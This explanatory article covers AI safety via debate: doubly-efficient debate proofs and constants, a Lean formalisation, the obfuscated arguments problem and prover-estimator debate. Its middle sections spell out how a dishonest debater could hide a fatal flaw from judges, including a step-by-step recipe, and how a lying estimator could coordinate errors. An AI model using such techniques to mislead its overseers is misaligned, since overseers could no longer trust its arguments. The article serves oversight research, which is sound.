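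Alice also has to state p before anyone knows the draw; otherwise she could set p just above it. This is why the debate takes T rounds, whereas in the transcript protocol Alice writes everything out at once.

Bob sees the draw before deciding whether to stop the debate. If he stops, Alice's probability goes to the judge, and he almost certainly loses if she stated it accurately. A dishonest Bob therefore has little to gain by stopping just because a draw goes against him.

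### Why the honest side wins

Theorem 6.2 applies to any problem that a K-Lipschitz program decides in T steps with queries of length l. Its protocol has completeness 3/5 and soundness 2/5, so the honest side wins at least 60 per cent of the time. Each honest debater needs time O(K² T log T), and the judge needs time O(K² + l log T) and makes O(K²) queries.

The proof treats an uninterrupted debate as a random run of M with a slightly different oracle, in which Alice's stated probabilities replace the real ones. If every stated probability is within 1/d of the real one, the Lipschitz condition limits the total effect on M's output to K/d, which is at most 1/150. This bound holds for any number of steps and however Alice distributes her errors.

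The proof must still show that larger errors get caught and that honest players rarely lose by bad luck. Suppose the true answer is yes. At each step, honest Alice simulates R = 192d² ln(100T) human answers and states the average. The chance that any of her T averages is off by 1/(8d) or more is at most 1/50, by a standard bound on sampling error. If Bob stops the debate without good reason, the judge's sample supports her with probability at least 49/50. M outputs 1 at least two-thirds of the time, so she wins with probability at least (2/3 − 1/150) × (49/50)², or about 0.634.

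Now suppose the true answer is no. Honest Bob makes his own estimate at each step and stops the debate if Alice's figure differs from his by 1/(2d) or more. If she is off by 3/(4d) or more, the chance that Bob misses the error or the judge fails to confirm it is less than 1/25. Smaller errors may pass, but they shift M's output by at most 1/150. Bob may also stop the debate by mistake, which adds at most 1/50 to Alice's chances over all T rounds. Her chance of winning is therefore at most 1/3 + 1/150 + 1/25 + 1/50 = 2/5.

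Most of that 40 per cent comes from M. When neither player breaks the rules, the verdict is the outcome of a single random run of M, and a run may be wrong up to a third of the time. Such a debate uses no human judgements, because Bob never sends a step to the judge.

The protocol saves human judgements only when K is below the square root of T. Without debate, an operator could run M once and have people answer its queries, which takes at most T judgements. The debate needs a number proportional to K², so for a chain with K close to T, it could need on the order of T² judgements. With 1,000 clauses, that is a million or more, while 1,000 would be enough to check the contract directly. The informal theorem in the slides by Brown-Cohen and colleagues states that O(1) queries are enough for any problem that a probabilistic algorithm can solve, without mentioning K. The theorem in the paper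 supports this only when K stays constant as T grows.

### Does caffeine help students learn?

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a researcher who wants a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of existing studies, on whether caffeine improves learning in college students. The researcher writes a plan in ordinary English:

1. Search the literature for studies on the topic.
2. Leave out any study with a clear methodological flaw, and keep only randomised controlled trials that measured final exam results after at least six weeks.
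3. Combine the results with a random effects model, which allows the true effect to differ between studies.
4. Use meta-regression to look for the sources of those differences.

This plan is the program M. Whether a study has a "clear flaw" is a matter of judgement, so M queries the human-judgement oracle for that instruction. Alice carries out the plan and records what someone would need to check each step, such as the passages that explain why she kept or dropped a study.

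Suppose Alice drops a study from the meta-analysis as flawed and states a probability of 3/4 that a person would agree. Bob thinks the study is sound and stops the debate. The judge sends this question and the relevant text to human raters, who never look at the rest of the meta-analysis. If close to three-quarters of them see a clear flaw, Alice wins. If only half do, Bob wins. With the dividing line set halfway between these two cases, a hundred raters would be enough to tell them apart nearly every time.

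If Bob accepts the figure of 3/4, the joint random number determines whether the study is kept, so it is kept in one run in four even though most raters would drop it. The researcher can avoid this by changing the plan to follow the majority of, for example, 101 raters for each study. A study that three-quarters of people consider flawed would then be dropped almost every time.

Majority rules of this kind also lower K. Suppose a contract passes only if a majority of 101 lawyers accepts each of its 1,000 clauses. If at least 90% of lawyers would accept any good clause and at most 10% would accept any bad one, K is below 4. The debaters must simulate 101 times as many answers, but the judge still samples human opinion on only one question. Majorities help much less when people are evenly split on a question.

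The example does not explain how the researcher would find K. K must be set before the debate starts, and nobody can test a plan written in English against every possible pattern of human opinion. K could be small if forty studies all point the same way, but it may be much larger if the conclusion depends on whether one disputed study is included. An operator who sets K too low loses the guarantee, because Alice could change the answer through errors too small for Bob to challenge.

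Theorem 7.2 covers the case where the researcher supplies no plan and asks only whether caffeine improves learning. The witness is now a plan written by Alice, with a justification for each part. M first confirms that every step of the plan is clearly correct, then carries out the plan. Completeness, soundness and resource bounds are the same as in Theorem 6.2, with K and T now describing the checking program. As before, the resource bounds exclude the search for a witness.

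The theorem requires a clear gap between how often good and bad proposals pass M's check. If the answer is yes, some witness must pass more than two-thirds of the time, and if it is no, every possible witness must pass less than a third of the time. The second condition is demanding because it covers any proposal that a capable model could devise to appeal to raters. The theorem does not apply if even one bad plan would persuade half of them.

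### How large the constant is

When K is constant, the O(K²) bound on queries means that the number of human judgements does not grow with T, though it may still be very large. With K = 1, d is 150 and r = 192 × 150² × ln 100, or about 19.9 million answers to a single question. At three minutes per answer, lawyers would need about a million hours. In the caffeine example, the judge would rule for Alice only if between 74.83 and 75.17 per cent of raters saw a flaw. With K = 5, r rises to about 500 million.

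Brown-Cohen and colleagues chose constants that keep the proof neat and didn't try to minimise them. Replacing their bound on sampling error with Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result, is an easy improvement that gives the same guarantee with a sixth of the answers. Under Hoeffding's inequality, the chance of an error of s or more in an average of N answers is at most 2e^(−2s²N), whereas the exponent in the paper's bound is −s²N/3.

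A larger saving comes from accepting less precision. The factor of 150 keeps the drift in M's output below 1/150, but the honest side only needs to win more than half the time. Setting d = 20K allows a drift of 1/20, and the rest of the proof goes through unchanged. For K = 1, the results are:

| Choice of constants | Honest side wins at least | Human answers to the disputed question |
|---|---|---|
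| As in the paper, d = 150 | 60% | 19.9 million |
| Hoeffding's inequality, d = 150 | 60% | 3.3 million |
| Hoeffding's inequality, d = 20 | About 56% | 59,000 |

The last version needs about three times as many repetitions to make the majority verdict equally reliable, but it still needs far fewer judgements than the others. Even so, 59,000 judgements are almost six times as many as it would take to read a whole 10,000-sentence contract, so the protocol saves human time only on much longer tasks. Better constants cannot remove the dependence on K², because the judge has to estimate a probability to within about 1/K, and halving the error of such an estimate takes four times as many judgements.

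In practice, the judge can often stop early. If Alice states 0.75 and the true share is 0.3, a few dozen answers are enough to show that she is lying. The judge needs the large samples only when her lie is close to the largest error the protocol allows.

The debaters need the same precision, which is probably the least realistic requirement in the theorem. With the paper's constants and K = 1, honest Alice has to know the share of people who would say yes at every step, with an error of at most a twelfth of a percentage point. If M takes a million steps, she simulates about 80 million answers per step in the theorem. A model that can estimate the share directly could skip the simulation, but it would still need that accuracy. With d = 20, the allowed error is about 0.6 percentage points, still far smaller than anyone could expect on a question such as whether a study has a clear flaw. If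 Alice is sincere but off by five points, the judge will rule against her when Bob objects.

The model also treats all disagreement as random. A quarter of raters might reject Alice's view because "clear flaw" is vague, or because they overlooked a flaw that is there. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future work might separate inherent randomness from the judge's lack of knowledge. Larger samples don't correct mistakes that most raters share, so those mistakes need a different treatment.

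### The machine-checked proof

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a version of Theorem 6.2 in Lean 4, a programming language for mathematical proofs in which software checks every step. Their main purpose was to learn Lean. Irving (2023) announced the work on a forum for Lean users in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, calling the theorem fairly simple and the paper "just a baby step".

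The formal protocol differs from the one in the paper. In the Lean code that Irving posted, the protocol makes the random draw with probability p, instead of having the debaters produce a number together, and Bob must accept or reject p before the draw. The formal proof therefore does not cover the joint coin flip, or a Bob who waits to see the result. The Lean version is the better design for an operator who runs both models, since the operator can supply the random numbers.

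The constants differ too, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues advise readers who are unsure to trust the formal ones. The Lean theorem gives both completeness and soundness as 3/5, whereas the paper gives soundness as 2/5. Irving explained in a forum reply that both Lean figures are probabilities of success and need only exceed one half. The paper's 2/5 is the chance that a dishonest Alice wins, so the two statements agree.

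According to *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the project's entry in the Lean package index Reservoir, the proof establishes correctness, counts only oracle queries as time, and does not cover memory use. Its theorem is slightly stronger than the paper's because it requires the Lipschitz condition only for the input being considered, while the paper's definition requires it for all inputs. The formal version therefore still applies to inputs on which a plan is robust, even if the plan is fragile on a few unusual ones.

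## How a debater with limited compute can hide a flaw

In the protocols described so far, Alice must go through every step of the computation. A recursive debate takes much less work. Alice splits her claim into a few subclaims, Bob picks the one he thinks is false, Alice splits that one, and they repeat this until the remaining claim is simple enough for a person to judge. With two subclaims per split and 30 rounds, the full argument contains about a billion simple claims, but Alice states only 60 subclaims and the judge rules on one.

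This works only if Bob picks a false subclaim every time. In *Debate update*, a December 2020 post, Barnes and Christiano report that a dishonest debater can often prevent this with an argument that contains a fatal error neither side can find. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but Bob has to guess which subclaim to attack. He usually ends up at a true one, and the judge rules for Alice. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

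### Debates about physics puzzles

The problem appeared in OpenAI's debates between people about physics puzzles, in which one debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. The puzzles came from the book *Thinking Physics*, whose short questions are tricky but need little mathematics. Barnes and colleagues wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90 per cent of the time after spending at most ten minutes on a debate.

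Free-text debates did not work reliably, even when able and motivated judges spent about an hour on each and could talk to the debaters. Dishonest debaters dodged questions and steered attention away from the weak parts of their case. The researchers therefore introduced recursion, so each round dealt with one disputed claim and the judge decided only the last round. They also began to screen judges, accepting people who answered all five questions on a critical reasoning test correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong.

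Recursion made it harder to dodge questions, but it didn't help when the honest debater could not find the error. Barnes played both sides of one debate about water squirting from two pipes. As the honest debater, she was confident that without friction the water would squirt equally far from both, since otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. As the dishonest debater, she used Bernoulli's principle, by which pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, to argue that one pipe would squirt farther. She was fairly sure this argument was flawed, but she could not say which step was wrong.

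Barnes and Christiano then built such arguments on purpose, as trees of questions and subquestions, for puzzles about icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string. They saw no easy way to find the flaw other than checking every question in the tree. As far as they could tell, they could build an argument like this for every physics puzzle they had been using.

This evidence is suggestive but not strong. Barnes told Filan (2021) in an interview that they had not robustly shown the effect by experiment. They had written several of these arguments, looked them over and concluded that a debater could become good at making them with practice. Irving wrote in the comments on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) that later studies of scalable oversight had been too underpowered to detect the problem.

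### A number that both debaters know is composite

The clearest example comes from number theory. A number is composite if it is the product of two smaller whole numbers, and one can often prove this without finding them. Fermat's little theorem implies that if 91 were prime, 2⁹⁰ would leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 91. The remainder is actually 64, so 91 is composite, but the calculation does not give the factors, 7 and 13. The Miller-Rabin test refines this idea and quickly recognises composite numbers hundreds of digits long, with a negligible chance of missing one. Nobody knows an efficient method for factoring such numbers, and RSA encryption relies on this difficulty.

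Barnes and Christiano use RSA-2048, a number N with 2,048 binary digits that is the product of two large primes. Both debaters run the test and know that N is composite, but Alice claims that it is prime. A recursive debate could go as follows:

1. If N were composite, it would have a factor no larger than its square root, which is roughly 2¹⁰²⁴. Alice claims that there is no factor in that range.
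2. She splits the range in half and claims that neither half contains a factor.
3. Bob knows that exactly one of these claims is false, and he picks a half.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 on that half until a single number is left, after about 1,024 rounds.
5. The judge divides N by that number. If there is a remainder, Alice wins.

If Bob guesses each time, his chance of reaching the factor is about one in 10³⁰⁸. He can't do much better without factoring N, because a reliable way to pick the right half would lead him to the factor in 1,024 picks. Alice can't factor N either, but she only has to say "no factor here" about every range.

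Bob can also offer a proof that the test is reliable. Barnes and Christiano have him claim that a certain lemma is true and that it implies the test always identifies composites correctly. Alice replies that one of these claims must be wrong, since she has shown that N has no factors, but that she does not know which. Bob says the same about her argument. Every claim of Bob's that the judge checks is true, and so are almost all of Alice's.

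Barnes and Christiano do not expect this example to defeat debate. Bob could probably convince the judge that an error in his proof would be much easier to find than a factor of N, so the failure to find one would count in his favour. The two kinds of argument are harder to tell apart in other subjects. Barnes told Filan that an argument about mechanics might seem fishy to her because arguments from energy are usually simpler, but in quantum physics she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like.

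### Which step of the 2018 argument fails

In the prime-counting debate of 2018, if Alice gives a false total, at least one of her half counts must also be false, and Bob has to say which. That a false half count exists follows from arithmetic, however little compute the debaters have, but Bob may be unable to identify it if his compute is limited. Irving and colleagues state their PSPACE result for "optimal play", which assumes that Bob always finds the right reply if there is one.

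Barnes and Christiano conclude that when debaters run in polynomial time, one can trust only answers to problems in the class MA. These are problems for which a polynomial-time computer can check a witness using random numbers. This means the debaters must be able to check the whole argument themselves, which loses most of the benefit expected from recursion.

Giving both debaters more compute does not solve this problem. If Bob could test a million candidates instead of one, his chance against RSA-2048 would rise from one in 10³⁰⁸ to one in 10³⁰². If Alice can choose the depth of the argument, each extra round requires one more split from her and doubles the number of places where the flaw could be, so twenty more rounds would cancel out a millionfold increase in Bob's speed.

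Reading Alice's private reasoning would not help Bob either, because she does not know where the flaw is. Cross-examination fails too, because every copy of Alice will say there is no factor in the range.

Giving extra compute to Bob alone can help in milder cases. A comment on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* discusses tasks such as finding the best item of some kind, where Alice offers the best she has found so far and knows that more work might turn up a better one. The operator can give Bob more compute and see whether the answer changes. With primality, Bob makes no progress unless he finds a factor, and no feasible increase in compute is enough for that.

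Bob gains little even if Alice's argument contains many errors. Barnes and colleagues describe a debate about counting in which both sides can only estimate the count over large ranges. Alice overstates the total and spreads the excess evenly over the parts. Each time Bob picks a half at random, he leaves behind about half of the remaining errors, so after about ten rounds a thousand errors are down to about one.

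### Constructing an obfuscated argument

Barnes and Christiano also give a general recipe. Alice picks a subclaim that is probably true if her answer is right and about 50 per cent likely if her answer is wrong. She asserts the subclaim, argues that it implies her answer, and then defends each claim in the same way.

An example from formal logic shows how a debater can hide a flaw. Let F be a false claim, and let A be a statement that neither debater can settle, such as that the 10³⁰th binary digit of π is 1. Alice claims that A is true and that A implies F. If A is true, her second claim is false, and if A is false, her first claim is false. Bob knows that exactly one of the claims is false, but he has only a 50% chance of picking the right one.

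To defend A, she takes another such statement, B. She claims that B implies A, and that if B implies A, then A is true. If A is false, exactly one of these claims is false, and which one depends on whether B is true. She defends "A implies F" in the same way with a third statement, C. One of her four claims is now false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. Every further round doubles the number of claims.

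The recipe requires subclaims that an honest debater might plausibly make, because a judge would be suspicious if, for example, digits of π came up in a dispute about a contract. Such subclaims may be hard to find. In a 2025 comment on the post by Brown-Cohen and Irving, Barnes wrote that it was "definitely plausible" that the recipe does not work for arbitrary claims.

### Why honest arguments look similar

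Rejecting every long argument that a single error would invalidate would also exclude many honest ones. Barnes and Christiano drew part of an honest argument about three icebergs, and it had more than 20 nodes even though only one branch had reached a claim simple enough to judge. An expert may reach the same answer quickly, using concepts and intuitions that a layperson can't check, so the version for the judge is longer and structured differently. The judge therefore can't conclude that an argument is dishonest just because it differs from how the debater reached the answer.

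A dishonest Bob can exploit this when Alice is honest by claiming that her long argument must contain an error, although he cannot locate it. If the rules favour Alice whenever nobody finds a flaw, a dishonest Alice can win with an obfuscated argument, but if they favour Bob, he can defeat sound arguments just by expressing doubt.

### The price of writing everything out

Doubly-efficient debate avoids the problem by giving up recursion and requiring the whole transcript. A debater would need about 10³⁰⁸ lines to defend the claim that RSA-2048 is prime by trying every possible factor, so she cannot make that argument. If the agreed procedure is the Miller-Rabin test, the transcript is short, and her opponent, Bob, finds any false line by running the test himself.

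Suppose Alice submits a pull request, which is a proposed change to a program that colleagues review before accepting it. In a recursive debate, she justifies only the parts of her code that Bob questions. In doubly-efficient debate, according to *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, she has to document how and why every piece of the code works, thoroughly enough to answer any plausible criticism in advance. For a line that sorts payments by date, she would have to explain why every payment has a date, what happens when two dates are the same, and why the sorting function behaves as expected in the version the company uses. She would have to do this for every other line too, even if Bob doubted none of them.

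Suppose the model can justify the change in 1,000 steps that are obvious to it, but each takes 1,000 smaller steps to explain to a person, so the full transcript has a million steps. In the two-level recursive debate described in *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, Alice writes the first 1,000 steps, Bob disputes one, and she expands only that one, for a total of 2,000 steps. But if one of the first 1,000 is false and neither debater knows which, Bob has to examine the expansions of all of them, and the recursion no longer saves work. Brown-Cohen and Irving give the example of a pull request that puts all the logic for a task into one giant Python function. The function is probably full of bugs, but neither its author nor a reviewer is likely to know where they are.

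Whether recursion is worth this drawback depends mainly on the length of the transcript. If the debaters have enough compute to write and check all of it, they don't need recursion. Barnes and Christiano point out that in this case even the debate could be dropped. Both sides could write out their proofs, and a model trained to imitate a human checker could check them. The transcript protocol is similar, with Bob as the checker.

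Robust arguments, whose conclusions fail only if many steps are wrong, are an exception. Suppose a conclusion can fail only if at least a tenth of the steps are false. If it does fail, 50 steps picked at random will include a false one more than 99 per cent of the time. Bob can therefore check a sample, and Alice gains little by hiding individual errors.

### Proposed remedies

One suggestion in the comments on the 2020 post was to let Bob start a second debate about whether Alice's argument is obfuscated. But his reasons may be impossible to lay out for a judge. He may have learned from solving many physics problems, rather than from step-by-step reasoning, that this approach tends to get messy.

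The 2020 rules already included two devices that might seem to help, but the first does not help Bob against an obfuscated argument. It lets a debater give up a small part of their score to choose where the next round goes. An honest debater gets these points back on reaching the flaw, while a dishonest one who steers the debate in circles does not. In an obfuscated argument, Bob never reaches the flaw, so he loses points each time and never recovers them.

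The second device lets debaters state probabilities that depend on earlier answers. Bob can say that the lower half of a range has a 50 per cent chance of containing no factor, and that if it contains none, the upper half certainly contains one. This expresses exactly what he knows, but the debate then continues in only one half, and his doubts about any single claim shrink with each round. In one of the honest physics arguments, the debaters' largest disagreement about a final claim was between probabilities of roughly 100 and 96 per cent. A judge would often have had to be at least 99 per cent sure to favour the honest side. A later protocol also has Bob answer with probabilities, but requires Alice to show where they are wrong. Barnes objects that this protocol does not solve the original examples, since it can reject honest arguments that are too fragile.

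In 2024, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* proposed that Bob ask trapdoor questions, which are hard for everyone except the person who wrote them. In the factoring debate, he multiplies two primes he has chosen and asks a fresh copy of Alice whether a certain range contains a factor of the product. If she confidently gives a false answer, he can prove her wrong, which shows that she claims to know things she does not.

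For this to work, Alice must be unable to tell Bob's questions from real ones, and Bob must be able to make up questions with known answers using little compute. The second condition can fail if every question asks for an input that a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles data irreversibly, turns into the same fixed output. Bob would then have to solve the puzzle himself to know the answer. If the required output varies from question to question, he can choose the input first and compute the output from it. Alice could also reply "I don't know" to Bob's questions, and nobody has found a useful way to formalise when two questions are similar enough for that to count against her.

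Christiano's idea of imitative generalisation is meant for knowledge that a model has picked up from data and cannot justify step by step. Barnes explained it to Filan with pictures of dogs. A model that has seen huskies only in snow may learn to recognise snow. To avoid this, developers search for a written guide that people find plausible and that helps them label the training pictures correctly. People would find "a husky looks like a wolf" more plausible than "a husky is a picture with snow in it". They then use the guide to label new pictures, and the model learns from their labels. For harder subjects, the guide would have to be as easy to optimise as a neural network and still make sense to people. Barnes said they had no version that seemed likely to work.

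The problem may also be rare in practice. In her 2025 comment, Barnes suggested that for most things debaters know, there may be a short honest argument that still holds despite one small error. Her counterexample is a model that learned to translate without seeing translated texts. Its knowledge consists of many small patterns, and there may be no short argument that a given translation is right.

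### Signs of obfuscation in a running debate

An operator can first compare Bob's confidence in the whole argument with his confidence in its parts. If he is 99 per cent sure that the main claim is false but spreads his suspicion evenly over the subclaims, he probably has not found the flaw. A reader of the 2020 post noticed this pattern in one of the physics examples, where the honest debater gave the probabilities one would expect from someone who knew only that the conclusion was false.

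Another check is to run the same debate several times. Copies of Bob will tend to attack the same subclaim if they can locate the error, and different subclaims if they are guessing. Over many debates, the operator can also compare Bob's initial confidence with his results. If he keeps losing debates where he was almost certain that Alice was wrong, and the judge finds nothing wrong with the final claims, either he is overconfident or her arguments are obfuscated.

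The operator can test how well Bob finds errors by inserting some into sound arguments of the same kind. The more often he finds them, the stronger the evidence that Alice's argument is sound when he finds no error in it. This test may overestimate Bob's ability, because randomly inserted errors are probably easier to find than ones Alice has learned to hide.

These signs are not enough to rule against Alice, because a dishonest Bob can fake uncertainty about a sound argument. It is safer to leave the debate undecided and ask her for a different argument, preferably a shorter one or one that draws on several independent lines of evidence. Barnes thinks the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better if they had argued this way more often.

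## Prover-estimator debate, in which the challenger gives probabilities

Obfuscated arguments work in recursive debate because Bob has to name a false subclaim. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (June 2025), by the three researchers who designed doubly-efficient debate, returns to recursion with different rules. The first preprint got a central definition wrong, and the researchers published a corrected version in July 2026.

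Under the new rules, Bob (the estimator) only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true. Alice (the prover) then picks one of his probabilities to dispute and says whether it is too high or too low. If she has hidden a flaw so well that even she cannot find it, she cannot tell which of his probabilities are wrong.

The paper compares this to code review. Finding a bug by reading code is hard, but a reviewer can often guess from the structure where bugs are likely and ask for tests. Alice therefore has to supply enough tests that her code looks sound even to someone who slightly doubts each test. If she submits code that nobody can follow, Bob gives low probabilities to her claims about it, and she can't show that any of those probabilities is unreasonable.

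### The rules

A debate has d levels, and at each level Alice splits one claim into q subclaims:

1. Alice answers the question yes or no.
2. Bob gives the probability that the correct answer is yes. A random draw with that probability produces a yes or a no, and Alice gets a small reward if it matches her answer.
3. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into q subclaims.
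4. Bob gives a probability for each subclaim, which may depend on how the draws for the earlier subclaims came out. Random draws mark each subclaim true or false.
5. A rule agreed in advance, such as a majority vote, turns these marks into a verdict on the current claim, and Alice gains or loses depending on how it compares with Bob's earlier probability.
6. Alice picks one subclaim, which becomes the current claim. They repeat steps 3 to 6 until they have gone down d levels.
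7. Alice says in which direction Bob's last probability is wrong, and a person judges the last claim.

Alice's reward in step 5 is the stake for that round × her direction × (verdict − p), where p is Bob's earlier probability, the verdict is 1 or 0, and the direction is +1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". Suppose Bob said 0.3 and Alice says this is too low. She gains 0.7 of the stake if the verdict is 1 and loses 0.3 if it is 0. If Bob's new probabilities are consistent with his old one, the verdict is 1 three times in ten, so her average reward is zero. Step 7 uses the same formula with the person's answer as the verdict. Bob's reward is always the negative of Alice's.

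So the debate ends with a score instead of a winner, and completeness and soundness become statements about Alice's average score. Each debate uses one human judgement. If that judgement concerns part of Alice's witness, the judge gets that part by cross-examining a copy of Alice that has seen none of the debate.

### A flaw that neither debater can find

Suppose Alice defends a false claim by splitting it into ten subclaims that must all hold. Exactly one is false, but neither debater can tell which, as when finding it would require factoring a large number. Bob knows that the main claim is false and gives it a probability of 0. He gives each subclaim a 90 per cent chance of being true and correlates the outcomes so that every draw marks exactly one subclaim false. The verdict is therefore always "false", which agrees with the probability he gave the main claim.

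Alice chooses a subclaim, probably a true one, and says that 90 per cent is too low. If it is true, Bob's estimate is off by 1/q, or 0.1. She then splits the subclaim into ten more and hides its possible flaw in the same way. The original subclaim has a one in ten chance of containing the flaw, so Bob gives each new subclaim a 1 per cent chance of being false. His error is now 1/q², or 0.01. After a third split it is 0.001.

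A person then judges the claim. In 999 debates out of 1,000, the claim is true and Alice gains 0.001 of the stake. In the other, she has picked the false claim by accident and loses 0.999 of the stake, so on average she gains nothing. In ordinary recursive debate, the same argument would have won her 999 debates out of 1,000.

### Why the rewards grow each round

Bob could also lie by giving a low probability to a true claim that Alice defends honestly. The rewards have to ensure that he doesn't gain from this, even if he can spread the error over many subclaims so that each probability is only slightly wrong.

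Suppose Alice claims that caffeine improves learning, and everyone has agreed to accept the claim if most of nine studies are sound and support it. Six meet both conditions. She can defend her claim about each study in the same way, with nine pieces of evidence of which six hold up, and defend each piece of evidence with nine more. At every level, a claim would fail only if at least two of its six true subclaims were false instead.

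Bob gives the main claim a 10 per cent chance of being true, which is an error of 0.9. To stay consistent, he needs the majority vote to fail in nine draws out of ten. He can do this by marking two of the six good studies, picked at random, as false in each of those nine. Each good study then has a 70 per cent chance of being marked true, so his error on any one study is 0.3. The same method reduces the error to 0.1 at the next level and to about 0.033 at the level after that. Each level divides the error by three, so rho (ρ) is 3 for this argument.

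The corrected protocol therefore multiplies the stake by ρ each round, ending at 1 for the human judgement. With ρ = 3 and three levels, the reward in step 2 is 1/81. Bob's lie saves him 0.9/81, or about 0.011, at that point. He has to pay for it when the truth comes out, either because he starts giving accurate probabilities or because a person judges the last claim:

| Where the truth comes out | Stake | Bob's error up to then | Bob pays |
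|---|---|---|---|
| First split | 1/27 | 0.9 | 0.033 |
| Second split | 1/9 | 0.3 | 0.033 |
| Third split | 1/3 | 0.1 | 0.033 |
| Human judgement | 1 | 0.033 | 0.033 |

Wherever this happens, Bob loses three times what he gained. If every round had a stake of 1, he would gain 0.9 at the start and could lose only 0.033 at the end.

Now suppose that Alice's argument holds only if all nine subclaims are true. Bob needs to mark only one false, so his error shrinks by a factor of nine at each level and is about 0.0012 when a person judges the last claim. With the same stakes, he loses far less than the 0.011 he gained. Alice told the truth throughout but receives only a fifth of the 1/81 she would have received if Bob had been honest.

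### Provability and stability

The guarantee for honest Alice depends on two conditions. Let 𝒜 be the set of strategies available to her, for example all the settings of a neural network of a given size.

A decomposition is 𝒜-provable if a single strategy in 𝒜 correctly answers the original question, every subclaim that can come up, and every question about the witness. The definition allows exceptions on a small fraction γ of questions. In short, Alice must know the answer to anything Bob or the judge might ask about her argument. This excludes arguments that Alice has good reason to believe as a whole but could not defend at every point.

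The second condition is ρ-stability. Suppose Bob's draws get each subclaim wrong with probability at most ε. The decomposition is ρ-stable if the verdict on the main claim is then wrong with probability at most ρε, however Bob coordinates the draws. This must hold every time a claim is split into subclaims. The caffeine argument has ρ = 3, and an argument that needs all nine subclaims has ρ = 9.

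*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* argues that stability is a natural requirement when the evidence is fuzzy. Meta-analysts test for something similar by dropping one study at a time and checking whether their conclusion holds.

### The error in the first preprint

The first preprint defined stability using conditional probabilities, whereas the corrected version uses marginal ones. A subclaim's marginal probability is its overall chance of being marked true, and its conditional probability is that chance given the results of the draws for the earlier subclaims. Under the first definition, an argument was stable if the verdict barely changed when every conditional probability was off by less than ε.

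The two definitions can give very different results. Suppose all nine of Alice's studies are good, a majority decides, and ε is 5 per cent. If every conditional probability is within 5 percentage points of the truth, mistakes about different studies cannot cluster. The vote is wrong only when five or more studies happen to be marked false, which occurs about three times in 100,000. If only the marginal probabilities have to be within 5 points, Bob can mark five randomly chosen studies false in 9 per cent of draws and mark all nine correctly in the rest. The vote is then wrong in 9 per cent of draws, even though each study is marked wrongly in only 5 per cent.

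Bob's conditional probabilities in those bad draws are very wrong, but Alice can exploit this only when such a draw occurs, so she gains little on average. An argument could therefore satisfy the first definition and still leave an honest Alice exposed to a coordinated lie, which breaks the original proof of completeness.

With marginal probabilities, ρ can never be less than 1, because Bob can always make just enough subclaims fail together to change the verdict. The first preprint required ρ to be below 1 and proved its main theorem for ρ = 1/2, so errors had to shrink at each level of the argument. Under the original rules, with ε = 0.05 and ρ = 1/2, stakes grew by a factor of 160 each round. The corrected version lets errors grow by a factor of ρ at each level and adjusts the stakes accordingly. It also shows that ρ-stability is equivalent to a bound on fractional block sensitivity, which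 complexity theorists already knew how to calculate.

### What the theorems promise

In the corrected version, Theorem 6.1 has two parts:

- Completeness: if the decomposition is 𝒜-provable and ρ-stable, each on at least a fraction 1 − γ of questions, then some honest Alice in 𝒜 has an expected score of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) against every Bob, however powerful. This holds on at least a fraction 1 − 2γ of questions.
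- Soundness: for every Alice in 𝒜 and every η > 0, there is a Bob who keeps her average score below (the fraction of questions she answers correctly)/ρ^(d+1) + η. His strategy is a circuit of size O(q·2^(3q)·n·d²/η²), where n is the length of the question and each gate may call on Alice.

With three levels and ρ = 3, honest Alice scores at least 1/81. An Alice who answers 70 per cent of questions correctly scores at most 0.7/81 against the right Bob, apart from the error term η.

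Theorem 6.2 gives the consequence for training in terms of a Stackelberg game, in which one player (the leader) commits to a strategy first, and the other (the follower) sees it and chooses the best response. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader has made the best commitment, given that the follower will respond this way. Alice has to lead because the proof constructs Bob's strategy from hers, so hers must be fixed first.

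According to the theorem, Alice answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of questions correctly in every approximate equilibrium of this kind. The proof shows that if she is wrong on some fraction of questions, a well-chosen Bob reduces her score by the same fraction. If she commits to honesty, her score stays close to 1/ρ^(d+1). Unless she is wrong on only a very small fraction of questions, she could raise her score by switching to honesty, so she is not in equilibrium.

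The decomposition may fail to be provable or stable on a few questions, but such questions have to be very rare, because honest Alice can lose about a whole point on each one and earns only 1/81 on an ordinary question.

These results hold only on average over questions, so a dishonest Alice may still do well on a particular question if she does badly enough on others. This guarantee is weaker than that of doubly-efficient debate, where an honest player wins on each question with a strategy that does not depend on the opponent's. Li and colleagues later recovered the stronger guarantee with different rules.

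### Building a Bob whom Alice cannot tell from the truth

The soundness proof requires Bob to give probabilities that Alice cannot distinguish from the truth. He does not need to know which subclaims are true, just as a weather forecaster who gives a 30 per cent chance of rain does not know whether it will rain. As long as nobody in the audience can pick out days on which the forecasts are too high or too low, nobody can make money by betting against them.

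In the formal version, a test takes a question, a set of answers to the subclaims and Bob's probabilities, and returns a number between −1 and 1. Bob's probabilities are indistinguishable from the truth, to within δ, if every test in a given collection has an average result that differs by less than δ between the true answers and answers drawn from his probabilities. The collection contains every test that a small circuit can compute with a few calls to Alice. One such test uses these calls to find which subclaim she would choose and in which direction she would bet, then calculates her reward. If the average result of this test differs by less than δ, she can't gain more than about δ from Bob's errors.

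Such a Bob can be built in steps, with Alice's strategy held fixed:

1. Start with a Bob who considers every pattern of true and false subclaims equally likely. There are 2^q patterns.
2. Look for a test that tells his probabilities from the truth by at least δ.
3. Adjust his probabilities slightly in the direction that makes this test less successful.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no test succeeds.

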